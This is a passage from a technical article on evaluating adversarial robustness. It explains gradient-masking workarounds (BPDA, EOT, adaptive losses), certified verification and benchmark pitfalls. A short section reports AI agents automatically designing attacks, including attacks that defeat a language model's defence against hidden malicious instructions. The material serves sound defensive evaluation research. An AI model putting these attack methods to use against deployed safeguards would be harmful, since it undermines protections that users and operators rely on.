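Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Values of 117 and 119 both become 112, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. But an attacker with a budget of eight levels can raise 117 to 121, which rounds to 128, so a change of four levels becomes a change of 16 after rounding.

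Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, restores a useful direction. The attacker runs the picture through the complete defence as usual, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If $g$ is a processing step that changes the picture only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

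$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $L$ is the attack's loss. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 112 and uses its sign to adjust the original value of 117. If the loss rises with brightness, two steps of two levels bring the pixel to 121, and the classifier now receives 128.

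The same method works inside a network. If layer $f^i$ has no useful derivative, the attacker finds a differentiable function with similar outputs and uses that function's derivative for that layer alone. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

Using the approximation in the forward pass as well would mean attacking a different network. Athalye and colleagues found this completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

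For some purification methods, the attack used a change of variables instead. The attacker writes the picture as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only pictures that the purifier leaves unchanged. The attacker can then omit the purifier from the calculation and search over $z$.

### Averaging over randomness

If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each picture, one gradient describes only one draw of $t$. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $n$ draws:

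$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x)), y\big).$$

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in 40%. An attack that uses a single draw moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. If the attack averages 40 draws, the sign is wrong only about 7% of the time. The attack that exposed ME-Net used 40 draws per step.

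Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the attack succeeds when the random draw is fixed. If it still fails, the defence has another obstacle that averaging over random draws will not remove.

Testing a defence can require both techniques, and developers still propose defences that these techniques break. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways of cleaning web-shop pages before an AI agent processes them. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker used BPDA for the compression and averaged over two draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. The samples were small, but for each defence, the 95% intervals under the two attacks do not overlap.

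### A loss that matches success

BPDA and EOT help an attack raise its loss, but that doesn't help if a higher loss does not bring the attacker closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if its optimiser maximises the loss perfectly.

One of the thirteen defences, by Roth and colleagues, shows how this happens. It adds random noise $\eta$ to the picture and measures how much of the predicted class's lead disappears. For predicted class $y$ and another class $i$, the detector computes

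$$\big(Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_y - Z(x+\eta)_i\big]$$

and rejects the picture if the result exceeds a threshold for any $i$. The idea is that noise changes the logits of a natural picture very little but disrupts an adversarial one. Suppose the threshold is 3. A natural picture whose lead falls from 6 to 5 passes. PGD might produce a wrong class with a lead of 30, which noise cuts to 12, so the detector rejects it. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change might produce a lead of 0.1, which noise turns into −4, and this fails too.

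PGD raises the cross-entropy loss by making the network as confident as possible in a wrong class, and the detector picks up that extra confidence. The original developers combined PGD with EOT, which made the wrong answer more resistant to noise but left the network just as overconfident in it. They reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary picture $x_t$ from another class and minimised

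$$\|Z(x+\delta) - Z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the network's logits for the attacked picture would match those for a natural one. This fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught only 17% of these pictures with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources. After they applied EOT to this new objective, it caught none.

The attack may not work as well if the detector protects an adversarially trained network. Earlier work had found it hard to make such a network's logits match those of a picture from another class. Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack would probably fail in that case and left the combination as an exercise for readers. An evaluator testing a retrained network with a detector may therefore need another loss function.

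### k-winners-take-all: a defence that breaks its own gradients

The k-winners-take-all defence, also among the thirteen, obscures gradients deliberately. It replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(v)_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } v,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

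In the setting that Tramèr and colleagues tested, each layer keeps a tenth of its values. For example, if a layer has outputs 0.90, 0.89 and 0.30 and keeps only its largest output ($k = 1$), the next layer receives (0.90, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the picture raises the second output to 0.91, the next layer receives (0, 0.91, 0), which may lead to a very different prediction. The gradient does not reflect this jump, because it measures only how the first output affects the result while that output remains the largest.

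A full network has many such layers, so it has a huge number of jumps. When Tramèr and colleagues moved a picture in a random direction, the true class's lead jumped repeatedly and stayed roughly constant between jumps, although the picture had changed by no more than 0.1%. They ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance.

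Their solution was to measure the loss over a wider area. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at every point below a shift of +1 level and 0.9 above it. The gradient is zero on both sides, but the loss at +3 is higher than at −3, so the attacker should move up. With many random shifts $\delta_j$, the same comparison gives an estimated gradient for the whole picture:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j.$$

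$L(x)$ is short for the loss at picture $x$. Tramèr and colleagues drew the shifts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8/255 and used $M = 20{,}000$ points per step. (The formula printed in their paper averages ordinary gradients at these points, which would miss the jumps. This is probably a slip, since the text proposes estimating gradients from finite differences.)

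The attack took 100 steps. The table gives its results for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Published robust accuracy | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

A ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack, so the new function removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training would have provided. The attack that generated the training examples had presumably failed in the same way as the test attack.

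The adaptive attack evaluates the network at 20,000 points in each of 100 steps, or two million times per picture, which is 400 times as often as Square Attack does in AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 7.40% for this defence, but that figure is for a different network, a DenseNet-121, and comes from an attack with far fewer queries, so it does not show that the DenseNet-121 is more robust.

The original developers relied on transfer attacks as their strongest test without gradients. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy unless the attacker has a nearly identical network that is easier to attack.

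### Leaderboard entries that AutoAttack overestimated

That exception applies to the largest correction near the top of RobustBench. The entry adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. The equation is designed so that its solutions settle at stable points, which should make the effects of small input changes die away. The attacker can generate adversarial examples on the original WideResNet, where gradients work normally, and test them on the extended network.

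Attacking MeanSparse requires a different adaptation. The defence replaces features close to their average with that average, so the gradient through them is zero. BPDA supplies a substitute derivative, which lets both versions of Auto-PGD work. The table compares each extended network with the network it extends.

| Added component | Original network | Extended network under AutoAttack | Extended network under adapted attack |
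|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Each addition seems to improve robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but each extended network does 0.6 to 2.4 points worse than the original under the adapted attacks. The neural ODE network would rank fifth by its AutoAttack score but is 16th on the leaderboard, which orders networks by their lowest known accuracy.

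The smallest of these losses is the least certain, because constraint relaxation also lowers the original network's score, to 73.59%. An evaluator should therefore put as much effort into attacking the original network as into attacking the extended one.

RobustBench marks the AutoAttack result for the neural ODE network as potentially unreliable, but not the two MeanSparse results. An evaluator who adapted the attack only after seeing a warning would have missed the MeanSparse failures. It is safer to adapt the attack whenever the defence adds a component that alters the gradients, whatever AutoAttack reports.

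### Can a program design the attack?

Adapting an attack takes expert work, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it "cannot be automated" because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, arguing that adaptive attacks consist of reusable parts and that a program can search through combinations of them. Their program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defended models. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger. A search can therefore improve on a fixed set of attacks, but it can only combine parts that someone has already included.

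An AI agent that reads the defence's code and writes its own attack has no such limit. Two of the 2020 authors, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well such agents break defences. Its first version, from March 2025, contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, along with 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half its clean accuracy.

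| Agent | Real defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% (11 of 51) | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the final version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July. The best result rose from 21% to 37% of real defences broken in about four months, partly because the later figure combines several agents.

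Carlini, Rando and colleagues split the work into four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, could compute gradients through 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. Most failures had little to do with security. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not contain. But when gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never worked out how to fix them, which the 2020 paper described as the part of the task that was impossible to automate.

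The benchmark's definition of a break also affects how to read its results. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy, and an attack counts only if it pushes accuracy below half of that, 43.57%. AutoAttack leaves it at 44.04%, so a good attack on an honestly reported defence can count as a failure. A defence that loses 20 points of its claimed robustness may also not count as broken. The score therefore does not measure how close an agent came to the best possible attack, and no agent could be expected to reach 100%.

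More recent agents are better at designing attacks, although the 2026 evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote, tested and revised attack algorithms. Against a language model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, their best algorithm succeeded every time, while the best existing method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing attacks, as Yao and colleagues would have predicted, and the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods. *Claudini* argues that every evaluation of a defence should include at least this kind of search. For image classifiers, Claude Opus 4's 30% is probably well below what current agents could achieve, since *Claudini* used the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

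The 2020 claim still holds for any fixed procedure, as the leaderboard entries above show. It looks much weaker for agents that study each defence separately, because Tramèr and colleagues recommended that human evaluators do the same. The agents are also cheap to try, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence for an attempt in the first version of the benchmark. However, many attempts end with code that does not run, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of robustness.

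### When to stop, and who should do the attacking

Failed attacks never prove robustness, so the evaluator needs another reason to stop. If the question is whether an added component helps, the evaluator can stop once an attack lowers accuracy to that of the same network without the component. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues did not try to reduce every defence's accuracy to 0%.

If accuracy stays higher, the evaluator has to show that the attack itself works. More steps and restarts should no longer lower accuracy, and the adapted attack should do at least as much damage as every simpler one, picture by picture. Carlini and colleagues add several tests for attacks on unusual defences:

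- Add the non-differentiable component to an undefended network and confirm that the attack breaks it.
- Run any newly invented attack on defences that others have already broken, or on a network built to be weak.
- Try attacks similar to those that defeated earlier defences of the same kind.

Finally, the evaluator should write down how each part of the defence might cause an attack to fail and test each possibility. Tramèr and colleagues worked this way and published their failed attempts along with the successful ones. An evaluator who has run out of hypotheses to test can reasonably stop and report the lowest accuracy found as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

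The developers of a defence are badly placed to make this decision, because every successful attack makes their result less impressive. Carlini and colleagues ask them to try as hard as they can to break the defence once it is finished. Good intentions may not be enough, since nearly all the developers of the thirteen defences had run adaptive attacks but stopped too early or attacked the wrong thing.

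Outside evaluators do not have this conflict of interest, but they often struggle to get the defence running. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues tried to run the code from 211 papers for their benchmark, they succeeded with only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Developers can make outside tests much easier by releasing the trained weights and a short script that runs the whole defence.

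Outside evaluators also have little to gain from testing only one defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so papers on attacks tend to cover eight or more defences at once. A defence may therefore remain unbroken only because nobody besides its creators has tried to attack it.

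## What vulnerability can remain after strong attacks have been run?

Suppose several outside teams attack a retrained network and none can push its accuracy below 44%. The network may still be weaker than this figure suggests. Every attack may have missed some adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, and some group of pictures may be far easier to attack than the rest, which the average would not show. An attacker may also rotate or blur a picture, which the usual threat model does not cover.

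### Proofs as a lower bound

Only a proof can rule out missed adversarial examples. Certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which a verifier finds such a proof, supplies the lower bound that attacks cannot:

$$A_{\text{cert}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \hat A_a(\varepsilon).$$

The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range that contains every value an attacker could produce. Suppose a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights $w_i$ and adds a bias $b$, and input $i$ can lie anywhere within $r_i$ of the value $c_i$. The neuron's output then stays within

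$$\sum_i w_i c_i + b \;\pm\; \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i.$$

For example, a neuron might compute $2x_1 - x_2$ from two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4, each of which the attacker may change by 0.1. The output is normally 0.6 and can move by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 either way, so its range is 0.3 to 0.9. ReLU leaves this range unchanged because all its values are positive. IBP passes the range to the next layer and repeats the calculation up to the logits. If the true class's logit range lies entirely above that of every other class, the proof is complete.

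The range is exact for one neuron but becomes too wide over several layers, because IBP ignores that neurons share inputs. Suppose a second neuron outputs $x_1$, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the true class's lead over its only rival is the first output minus the second, plus 0.15. This lead simplifies to $x_1 - x_2 + 0.15$ and never falls below 0.05, so the network is robust at this picture. But IBP subtracts the second neuron's highest value, 0.6, from the first neuron's lowest, 0.3, then adds 0.15 and gets a lowest lead of −0.15. No attacker can reach that value, since $x_1$ would have to be 0.4 and 0.6 at once. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

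Complete verifiers remove this slack by dividing the problem into cases. A ReLU is linear if its input keeps the same sign throughout the permitted region, so it needs no division. If the input can have either sign, the verifier treats the two cases separately and computes tighter bounds for each. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier has proved every case or found an adversarial example. With 30 neurons whose inputs can have either sign, there may be about a billion cases, and a larger perturbation budget creates more of these neurons.

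RobustBench includes a five-layer convolutional network whose upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are nearly equal. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64% and its provable accuracy is 32.24%. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images withstand AutoAttack without being proven robust. The network of Mądry and colleagues has higher accuracy both with and without an attack, but the leaderboard lists no lower bound for it.

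### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to certify

Adversarial training and certified training approach the worst-case loss from opposite sides. PGD finds one harmful change, so the loss it produces is at most the worst-case loss. IBP allows for every permitted change and some impossible ones, so its loss is at least the worst-case loss:

$$L_{\text{PGD}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

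Ordinary adversarial training lowers only the left-hand side. It does not keep the ranges narrow as they pass through the layers, so a network can resist every known attack and still have bounds too loose to prove that it is robust.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured the difference on two convolutional networks with the same seven-layer architecture, a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher against PGD. They trained the student to give attacked pictures the probabilities that the teacher gave the clean versions, while also minimising the IBP loss. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

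| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student with IBP loss | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's robust accuracy is known to within 0.85 points, but the student is almost 20 points less accurate than the teacher on clean images and about five points less accurate under attack. A developer who needs a guarantee might accept that loss, while one who wants the best performance against known attacks would choose the teacher.

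The "about 0%" is based on only the first ten test pictures. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on each and obtained no proofs. Even if a quarter of all test pictures were provable, ten failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time. However, they also obtained no proofs for their other four teachers, including an MNIST network that kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.1. AutoAttack fails on nearly all of that network's pictures, so the missing proofs must mostly be due to the difficulty of verification or weaknesses that AutoAttack cannot find.

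The first explanation is more likely for standard adversarially trained networks. Stronger attacks have lowered their scores only slightly since AutoAttack appeared, so the teacher's true robust accuracy is probably close to 41.99%. But nobody has proved this, and attacks can miss errors that other methods find. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst permitted input with an exact optimisation method that tracks each ReLU's state. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method found markedly worse inputs than PGD.

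### The state of verification in 2025 and 2026

The organisers of an annual verification competition run every tool on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with linear bounds that are tighter than intervals. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write the code, came second.

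One set of problems came from convolutional networks trained for certification. Before the competition, the set's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The table gives the results for the four CIFAR-10 networks. The last column counts both certified and undecided pictures, so it shows the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

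| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 2/255, the narrower network has almost six points more certified accuracy, but the wider one could still be more robust. A ranking by certified accuracy may therefore reflect which network is easier to verify. Across all six networks, the verifier reached its time limit on 2,994 pictures and left them undecided, after using about 35 days of computing time on them. Ladner and colleagues report the proposer's warning that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for further progress.

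Larger networks are harder still. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the budget for them is 1/255. Its ImageNet problems use a network with 138 million weights, but some allow changes to only one pixel.

Newer training methods have improved certified accuracy very little at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, a well-tuned version of plain IBP training, which dates from 2018, reached 35.28%, and the best newer method for ReLU networks reached 35.84%. Clean accuracy improved more, from 48.51% to 53.69%. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its output can change, did better on both measures, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy.

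Some of the reported progress also came from uneven tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method with a similar search and compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy each could reach. Many older methods did better than their published results, and recent advances looked much smaller, especially at larger budgets.

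A certificate also depends on correct software. In the 2026 competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. This happened once for α,β-CROWN and 94 times for the fourth-placed tool. Rounding causes some of these errors, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. To catch false proofs, one set of problems includes adversarial examples placed where PGD has difficulty finding them. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

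### Do planted pictures reveal the worst cases?

Even when measured exactly, robust accuracy is an average. A network with 50% robust accuracy might keep 80% on one class and 20% on another, and an attacker who can choose the picture will choose one that is easy to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, November 2026) proposed a way to look for the weakest cases. It borrows an idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and test how the model treats them.

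The main experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and had five steps:

1. Train a reference network with the defence and find the runner-up class $r$ for each correctly classified training picture.
2. Estimate how small the true class's lead over $r$ could become under attack.
3. Take the 500 pictures with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set, and replace their correct labels with $r$. The pictures themselves stay the same.
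4. Train a new network with the same defence on the altered data.
5. Select the canaries to which the new network gives the false label, and use 20-step PGD to push each one back to its true label.

The estimate in step 2 treats the lead $m(x) = Z(x)_y - Z(x)_r$ as linear in the pixels:

$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1.$$

With the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, the network learned the false label for 337 of the canaries (67.40%). At 8/255, the attack restored the true label on 91.10% of these. Two further training runs gave 88.45% and 88.99%, so the result was not due to chance in training. An ordinary attack on correctly classified test pictures succeeded only 36.82% of the time. Jung and Szyller concluded that the canaries expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses.

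However, the two rates measure different things. The 36.82% is how often an attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which is the harm a defence should prevent, while the 91.10% is how often an attacker can turn a wrong answer into the right one. The canaries are also training pictures chosen for their closeness to a decision boundary, and their false labels contradict what the network learns from thousands of similar pictures, so those labels are probably easy to undo.

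Jung and Szyller's control experiment supports this explanation. For each canary, they picked an ordinary training picture of the same class with a similar score and left its label unchanged. The network gave the runner-up label to 119 of these controls (23.80%), and the attack restored the true label on 99.16% of those. It needed smaller changes than for the canaries, averaging 2.82 levels compared with 3.87. High recovery therefore does not depend on planting false labels, since ordinary mistakes near a boundary are at least as easy to reverse.

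Closeness to the boundary also explains little of the result. When Jung and Szyller chose canaries at random, recovery was still 80.00% with random false labels and 85.07% with runner-up labels. These rates come from only 15 and 67 pictures, because the network rarely learned random canaries' false labels, but both are far above 36.82%. The common factor is that every attack aimed at the true class.

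In another experiment, they varied how many copies of each canary the network saw.

| Copies in the training data | Canaries given the false label | Recovery among these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 65.88% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 65.60% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 47.60% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 35.88% |

Planting each picture once made no real difference to recovery, and repeating it made recovery harder. The recovery rate therefore seems to measure how weakly the network has learned a false label. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a recovery rate of only 64.29%, although its ordinary attack success rate of 38.65% was close to that of PGD training. Jung and Szyller take such differences as information about each defence's weakest behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the TRADES network, which had learned 98.00% of the false labels, had memorised them more firmly.

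They also audited two certified defences and found no successful attack within any certified region, but the guarantees were much weaker around canaries. For a network trained with IBP combined with linear bounds, the average certified distance was about 12 levels for ordinary pictures and two for canaries. Here too, because canaries have false labels, their small distances are not equivalent to small distances around correctly labelled pictures.

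The audit is also limited in practice because it adds canaries to the training data and trains a new network, so it tests the training method rather than the network a developer plans to use. In the main experiment, clean accuracy fell from 84.22% to 81.16% after the canaries were added.

A fairer test of the same idea would not change the training data. The evaluator could use a separate reference network to choose test pictures with low scores, attack them so that the retrained network mislabels them, and compare the attack's success rate on these pictures with its rate on all test pictures. Reporting robust accuracy by class would also help. The robustness curves of Scionis and colleagues would be useful too, since the pictures that fail at the smallest perturbation budgets are the most vulnerable.

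### Changes outside the threat model

Robustness under one norm covers only part of the region that another norm permits, so the rest needs separate testing. If the Euclidean length of a change is at most 8/255, or about 0.031, no single value can move by more than eight levels. A proof for the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore also covers $\ell_2$ changes up to 0.031, but this is only a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Conversely, a proof for that $\ell_2$ budget covers all $\ell_\infty$ changes on CIFAR-10 up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3 levels.

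Proofs for $\ell_2$ changes have been especially hard to obtain. Many verifiers enclose the permitted region in a box, and the corners of a box around a ball in $n$ dimensions are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture. Until recently, tight $\ell_2$ proofs were available only for networks whose training had limited how quickly their outputs could change. The method in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the region's true shape from layer to layer. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without such training, it raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5%, and by more with branch and bound.

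The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues beat AutoAttack under $\ell_2$ mainly on networks that had not been trained against that norm. An evaluator who runs only AutoAttack may therefore overestimate how well robustness transfers to norms not used in training.

Even under the same norm, a network can lose its robustness when the attack budget is not far above the one used in training. This happened to one of Durgule's clothing classifiers when the attacker's budget doubled. Jung and Szyller point to a large body of work in which defences typically weaken above their training budget and may fail under other norms or attacks.

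Rotations and small shifts are large changes in all of these norms. If a picture moves sideways by one pixel, a pixel at a sharp black-and-white edge can change by 255 levels, although a person would hardly notice. An $\ell_\infty$ test at 8/255 excludes such a change. To test robustness to rotations, for example, the evaluator needs a different threat model, such as all rotations of up to ten degrees, and an attack that searches over the angle instead of the pixels.

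Common corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression also need separate tests. They are not optimized to fool the network, as attacks are, but they often change images far more. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests image classifiers on 11 common corruptions and 12 adversarial perturbations (four attacks under each of three norms). It cautions that, for networks trained from scratch, earlier work found only a weak correlation between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness to natural changes in the data.

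A network that is weak against attacks is not necessarily weak against corruptions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes this point about medical classifiers, where features that an attacker can easily exploit are not necessarily fragile when the contrast or sharpness changes. The study therefore measures the two weaknesses separately, using AutoAttack at 4/255 for attacks and blurred, noisy and compressed images for corruptions. A developer who retrains a medical classifier should do the same, because adversarial training may suppress features that were useful on ordinary scans.

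Verifiers have begun to cover some physical changes, but only very small ones. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera moving through a room. Its designers work out the range of values each pixel can take during the movement, and the verifier treats these ranges like any other permitted region. Typical movements are 0.01 mm forwards or a rotation of 1/4000 of a degree. Another set joins a digit classifier to a generative network that shears the digits, so the verifier can search over amounts of shear. Both sets cover far less than a robot or a car would encounter.

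### Is the usual budget realistic?

Other researchers object instead that the threat model allows too much. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, called AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong", because even a simple detector can recognise the images it produces.

They attacked an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with several methods and passed the results to a detector. The detector applies a Fourier transform, which separates a picture into patterns of different fineness, and a standard classifier then decides from the strength of each pattern whether someone has altered the picture. Lorenz and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped detection:

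$$\text{success under detection} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{share of attacks the detector misses}.$$

The table gives this measure for a detector whose only input is the picture. Without the detector, every attack in the table succeeded at least 99% of the time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | ImageNet, 64×64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 11.00% | 4.33% |
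| PGD | 0.00% | 11.67% | 4.33% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 42.67% | 48.33% | 46.00% |

The detector caught every AutoAttack example on CIFAR-10, but did little better than chance against DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. On ImageNet, it caught more AutoAttack examples when the images were larger. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to practical systems with higher resolutions, and that an overly strong benchmark could hold back useful defences.

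The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, partly because the network had no defence. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works, which is tiny on an undefended network, whereas AutoAttack may use all eight levels even where one would be enough. The median distances measured by Dong and colleagues showed that attacks need much larger changes on a retrained network. DeepFool's advantage over the detector might therefore shrink or disappear on the networks that RobustBench ranks.

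Second, none of the attacks accounted for the detector. Tramèr and colleagues completely defeated another detector by adapting their attack to it. The Fourier detector might hold up better, but only an adaptive attack could establish that. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, the detector's accuracy scores also imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

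Robust accuracy at 8/255 poorly predicts how often attacks will succeed in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of that size sometimes make an image no longer look like its label, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice might well prefer smaller ones.

The budget's main purpose is to make claims testable, not to forecast. With a fixed norm and limit, anyone can check whether an attack was allowed by subtracting the original picture from the altered one and seeing whether any value has moved by more than eight levels. They can then run the network on the altered picture. A claim that a network resists "realistic" attacks can't be tested this way until someone defines which changes are realistic.

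A robustness claim covers only the changes it specifies, so only those changes can refute it. Suppose a developer reports 44% robust accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, and someone then fools the network by rotating pictures by 20 degrees. The rotated pictures lie outside the stated region, so the 44% may still be correct. One new adversarial example within the budget would not refute it either, because the figure already allows for errors on 56% of pictures. An attacker must fool the network on enough additional pictures to bring the accuracy below 44%. A single adversarial example within the certified region, however, would disprove a certificate.

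The rotation does refute broader claims, such as that the network is "robust" or safe to use on a moving camera. A developer who wants to make such a claim should define the permitted rotations, attack the network using them, and report the result beside the $\ell_\infty$ figure.

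## How well do two recent published comparisons stand up?

Two studies from August and September 2026 compare ordinary models with retrained ones. In the first, Durgule attacked each clothing classifier directly. The second tested network-intrusion detectors on stored examples from another model, so its results support a much narrower conclusion.

### Three clothing classifiers

Durgule compares one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST and avoids several common errors. All three networks share an architecture, and each was tested with fresh attacks, using three restarts, on all 10,000 test images.

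The study's main question was whether the path of an attack reveals how robust a network is. Durgule ran PGD once, from a random starting point, on each of 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network. The data recorded included the loss at each step, the first step at which the network made an error, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients. The next table lists these records for attacks at a budget of 0.1, alongside the networks' accuracies.

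| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 | Average final loss | Gradient similarity at the first step | When pictures first fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Rises steeply | Moderate, then falls | Mostly after the first update |
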